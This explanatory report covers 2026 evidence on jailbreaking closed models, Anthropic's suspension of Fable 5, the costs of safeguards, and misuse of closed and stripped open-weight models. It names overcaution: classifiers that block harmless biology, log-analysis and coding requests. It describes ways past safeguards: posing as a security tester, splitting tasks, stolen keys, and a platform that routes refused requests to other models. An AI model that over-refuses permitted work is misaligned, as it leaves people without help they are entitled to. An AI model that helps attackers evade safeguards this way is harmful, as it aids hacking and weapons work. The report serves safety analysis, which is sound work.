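The zeros also depend on which attacks FAR.AI tried. It found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although the British experts had developed one in six hours. OpenAI had updated the model's safeguards after the experts' test, so their jailbreak may no longer have worked. But FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful and usually cost more. Its result is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist widely available attacks, but weaker evidence that they would resist a skilled attacker who studies one model.

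Robustness varied by subject as well as by company. Ten of the tester's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI seems to have improved its protection against biological misuse without making the model more robust in general.

Part of that zero might come from strict grading. The researchers used another model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and in biology it missed a third of the answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. But the method did find ten jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, so the improvement is probably real.

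The researchers collected ten answers to each request from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to help them decide what a harmful answer should contain. This is a small illustration of the substitution argument, since the people testing closed models' safeguards first got harmful answers from an open-weight model. But the researchers judged answers by how relevant, specific and complete they were, and didn't check whether following them would work.

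Someone whom Fable 5 refuses may not need an open-weight model, because they can try less protected closed models such as Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, if those models are good enough for the attack. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT Agent that July. They argue that xAI and Google could fix most of their models' weaknesses with publicly described defences that other companies already use.

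### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended both three days later because of a US government order. A jailbreak seems to have prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

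The jailbreak was narrow, at least by Anthropic's account. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a demonstration that had found a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any of the hacking ability that made Mythos 5 unusual.

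The company wanted its products back on sale, so it had reason to describe the jailbreak as minor. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic, the American and British governments, and private companies spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This is a strong objection to treating all jailbreaks alike, but it doesn't settle how serious a narrow jailbreak has to be before the government should act.

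Anthropic has since drafted a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by adding up four scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily someone can discover it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a grade of 0, regardless of its grades on the other three criteria. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could do so would have been severe, but it would get a 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

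This scale applies the idea of marginal risk to a single jailbreak. It is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but the grade depends on other companies' models as well as the developer's safeguards. Each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, some jailbreaks of closed models get a lower severity grade, so a developer could report fewer serious jailbreaks every year without making its own model more robust.

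### What stronger safeguards cost

Anthropic made Fable 5 harder to jailbreak partly by blocking requests that it knew were probably harmless. Its classifiers stop requests that come close to dangerous subjects, and Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin. Someone who finds a narrow jailbreak may then get answers only to requests within the margin, and nothing seriously harmful. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it thinks the jailbreaks reported by the end of June only got answers to requests within it.

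The company's description of its cyber safeguards shows who pays for this.

| Kind of security work | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block it |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Breaking into a client's systems with permission to test them | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known professionals |
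| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow much of it but block a large fraction |
| Harmless | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an intrusion | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

People who test clients' defences for a living therefore lose much of the help Fable 5 could give them. Even the last row has exceptions. In July, closed models refused to analyse a log for Hugging Face's investigators. The classifier that Anthropic trained to stop the Amazon technique made the problem somewhat worse because it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

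The safeguards were more disruptive in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and a weaker model answered them instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic chose to release the model early for everyone else and let biologists wait. By August, it had rewritten the classifier's rules in more detail with advice from experts and retrained it, which led to the 85% cut in blocked biology requests described earlier.

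That improvement mostly helped doctors and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company says the subjects it still blocked are hard to separate from weapons work. Its example is captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. A request to study that venom could come from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic has since started a programme that gives verified life scientists less restricted access to its models.

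Stronger safeguards also require more staff and reduce customers' privacy. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cyber safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which it admits has hurt its relations with customers. A smaller company might struggle more with these demands than with the computing needed to run the classifiers.

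### What an attacker now pays

Experts now need hours, and possibly much longer, to jailbreak the best-defended closed models for help with biological weapons or hacking. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took seven hours to develop one attack, and the institute expects that a beginner would take far longer to develop a similar one. That much work could stop someone who works alone and has no experience with jailbreaks, but a well-funded group could easily manage it. Jailbreaking may be harder for real attackers than for expert testers, who usually have the developer's permission and don't risk being banned or reported.

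Jailbreaking a closed model can also suddenly become much easier. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and thousands of people can then use it with little effort or expense until the developer notices. Unlike the maker of an open-weight model, the developer can then block it for everyone. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks, which may keep that period short. But it doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, and it wrote in June that someone would probably find universal ones eventually.

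## Which models attackers use and how much help they get

According to the substitution argument, people will move to a stripped open-weight model when a well-protected closed model refuses their requests. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes users who switched models after refusals, though not necessarily to an open-weight one.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was going to host the proposed research, which aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. Because refusals annoyed these customers, the platform's developer had programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

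Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that hid the users' locations, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject reached Claude.

These users knew about the alternative models, and someone had automated the switch for them. But Anthropic does not identify those models as open-weight, and people who can reach a less protected closed model don't need an open-weight model stripped of safeguards. Anthropic also does not claim that the scientists meant harm, since similar research can help develop vaccines.

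Another researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, a topic that the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block. The researcher instead exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker and less protected models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. The safeguards therefore reduced the help but didn't stop the project. The best open-weight models of May 2026 would probably have been more useful than the year-old Sonnet 4, so the researcher may not have known about them or may not have wanted the trouble of using one.

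In three other biology cases, the users had little need to bypass the safeguards. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour, and two projects on toxins went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic designed its classifier to stop beginners from making known weapons, not to judge the intentions of experts whose work could lead to either a medicine or a poison. The company concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biology help only to verified users.

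### Attacks with closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. The group broke into a few of them. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing defences and by splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same largely automated approach in every class of attacker it investigated.

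A state group could presumably have run an open-weight model on its own computers. It chose Claude, which suggests that it valued the better model or the convenience. But it had found a fairly easy way past the safeguards, so we can't tell from this case what it would have done if the jailbreak had taken weeks.

Some attackers use closed models through other people's accounts. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, tracking 42 targets and breaking into at least 14. The month-long campaign used stolen keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model and through which the customer is billed. Identity checks are less useful against stolen keys, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer who may already have passed them.

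A ban can also come too late to undo the help. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could run offline.

Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found none of the reported misuse on its Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason. But Fable 5 came out only in June, the government order kept it off the market for part of that month, and the investigations ended in August. Older models may also have been good enough for these attackers.

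Police and researchers have linked closed models to terrorist cases too. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people. Indian investigators allege that the main accused had used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to build an explosive rocket, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is hard to say what ChatGPT contributed, because the bombers used a car, not a rocket, and YouTube would have been available even if ChatGPT had refused.

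Antonia Juelich, a researcher on AI and terrorism, found more extensive use in Nigeria when she interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival faction. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, she writes that since 2023 they had used major frontier systems to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and improve their security. dexteringram's *The Handler Was the App* retells one example, in which a commander asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the trenches around army bases. His riders practised until they could do it, then captured a base. A model can't easily refuse such a question, because a stunt rider might ask it too.

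### Evidence of misuse of stripped models

Stripped models are plentiful. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face hosts more than 6,000 models stripped with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that models stripped with this method outnumber those stripped in other ways on the site. In autumn 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on the site that advertised models without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

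The totals differ partly because people searched for different terms at different times. Neither the totals nor the download figures show what anyone did with the models. Yacine Jernite, who works on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, objects to treating stripped models as harmful in themselves, since refusals also block useful work such as the company's own investigation.

Tech Against Terrorism found that copies with their safeguards removed typically appear less than three days after a popular open-weight model is released. Within a day of one Alibaba release, it found copies advertised as stripped. One ran on a laptop and answered requests about explosives and a toxin.

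Cases of actual misuse are much scarcer. WXXI News describes a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research blowing up a building, but the claim is unverified. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for software that strips safeguards from models. The exchange shows interest in such tools, but not that anyone used them. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. The best-documented misuse is the production of child sexual abuse images.

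### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A closed provider can search its own records for misuse. In one study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can compile a similar list for models that people run at home, because those models work without an internet connection and any records are on the user's own machine.

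Suppose 200 attackers use closed models and 800 use stripped ones. If providers catch 10% of the first group and police discover 1% of the second, the public will hear of 20 cases involving closed models and eight involving stripped ones. Closed models will look more than twice as popular with attackers, even though only a fifth of attackers use them. The true detection rates are unknown, so the number of known cases can't show which kind of misuse is more common.

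One of Anthropic's cases shows how the bias arises. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build targeting software and also connected that software to a model running on a private network. Anthropic discovered the private model only because the researcher was using Claude as well.

Juelich's interviews are therefore especially valuable because they don't rely on a provider's records, and former fighters could have told her about any model. They are good evidence that one violent group found mainstream AI good enough for its purposes. But she conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, and they covered use going back to 2023, when stripped models were weaker and harder to make, so a group starting today might choose differently.

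Police can find a local model on a seized computer if they know what to look for, whereas an AI company may give them a suspect's conversations in readable form. Tech Against Terrorism has identified 30 cases in which AI assisted terrorist plots or attacks, with more than 70 people killed in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). That total includes everyone killed in the attacks, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the AI caused.

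### How models answer requests about terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism also tested how readily models help with terrorism. Its pilot benchmark, published in July 2026, covered 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. It produced 2,339 graded answers across 26 kinds of terrorist activity, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. The testers asked each question once and did not try to jailbreak the models.

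Almost a third of the answers gave what the organization calls "meaningful uplift", help that an ordinary web search would not easily turn up. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning and then gave the help anyway, so a test based only on the opening words would have counted these as refusals. Changing the stated purpose to research, with the technical question unchanged, raised the models' compliance rate from 17% to 42%.

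In the pilot, closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight models with their refusals intact. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The two models stripped of safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests, far more than the intact models did.

A larger test that autumn had similar results. Three in five of the more than 130 models tested failed, meaning they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. CBS News reports that open-weight and closed models scored about the same, but models stripped of their safeguards always failed. Removing the safeguards from one small Meta model lowered its score from 97 to about 3.

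In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The best closed models may be hard to jailbreak for help with biological weapons, but someone planning a bombing may not need anything other than a popular chatbot.

These tests grade the text that models produce. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its newer benchmark measures whether a model provides what somebody asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". So "uplift" in the pilot doesn't mean a measured increase in anyone's chance of carrying out an attack.

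### Whether beginners can use the help

Measuring that increase requires comparing how people do on a task with and without a model, much as Greenblatt suggested in 2024. Hong and colleagues did this in a laboratory with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of biology tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, or four people and five if the groups were about the same size.

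The result counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, because so few people in either group finished that one or two more successes would have changed which group did better. The novices were also working on an assigned task, whereas a committed group could take longer, practise more or recruit someone with experience.

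In the earlier calculation, safeguards can prevent little if even the closed model hardly raises an attacker's chance of success. This may have been true of beginners in biology in 2025. It may have changed, since Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached its threshold for helping beginners. But nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so the strongest evidence about beginners still comes from models more than a year old.

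Some researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much, even as models improve. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It thinks biological weapons would still require laboratories, materials and practical experience that most groups lack. This is a good reason not to expect sudden use of exotic weapons, but a weaker reason to dismiss stripped models, because they are also cheap and easy to get.

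### Which attackers a refusal can stop

The effect of a refusal depends on how skilled attackers are and how long they will keep trying. The table sorts attackers by both. The sorting is a judgement based on the cases above, and nobody knows how many attackers belong in each row.

| Attacker | Likely response to a refusal | When the refusal could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and impatient, such as someone acting on impulse | Rewords the question, tries another popular chatbot or gives up | When the other popular chatbots refuse too |
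| Unskilled but patient, such as a lone plotter preparing for months | Looks for a jailbreak or a stripped model | When stripped models are not good enough for the plan |
| Skilled but impatient, such as a gang stealing data | Uses stolen access or whichever model works soonest | Rarely, for routine break-ins |
| Skilled and patient, such as a state hacking group | Disguises the work, combines models or trains its own | When the plan needs the best closed model |

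Impulsive people are the most likely to give up when a model refuses to help, but the attacks they can carry out often need little help from AI. A refusal may still matter because it denies them encouragement as well as information. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, told WXXI News that some models stripped of safeguards respond enthusiastically to plans for a bomb, and he worries about how this affects someone with no other social contact.

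A refusal could prevent the most harm when an unskilled but patient person wants to make a biological weapon. This person needs the model's expertise and would struggle to develop a new jailbreak. But the benefit depends on whether the closed model would help a beginner substantially more than the best open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, and no laboratory trial has tested this.

Skilled attackers lose less than unskilled ones when a closed model refuses to help. The criminals in Anthropic's report mostly used familiar techniques, such as stolen passwords and known flaws, and AI mainly saved them labour. Open-weight models can now do much of that work. A state group that needs a working attack on a well-protected browser has fewer substitutes, so a refusal might delay it by months, or it might hire more people instead.

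### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock, Juelich and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to explain how it happened. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons.

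In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he expects a very large attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. He and his co-authors define a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The Delhi bombing, which killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20, appears to fall short of that threshold.

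Casper's prediction would fail if the attackers had used a closed model with strong safeguards. He thinks this unlikely because he considers closed models very secure, though not perfect, when their developers use every layer of safeguards. The prediction covers weakly protected closed models as well as open-weight ones, so if it came true, it wouldn't by itself show that attackers prefer stripped models.

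He also expects attackers to have more models to choose from soon. He says open-weight models have reliably stayed about six months behind closed ones, so one with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might arrive around Christmas 2026. If attackers then run such a model on their own machines, investigators may have to recover those machines to check his prediction.
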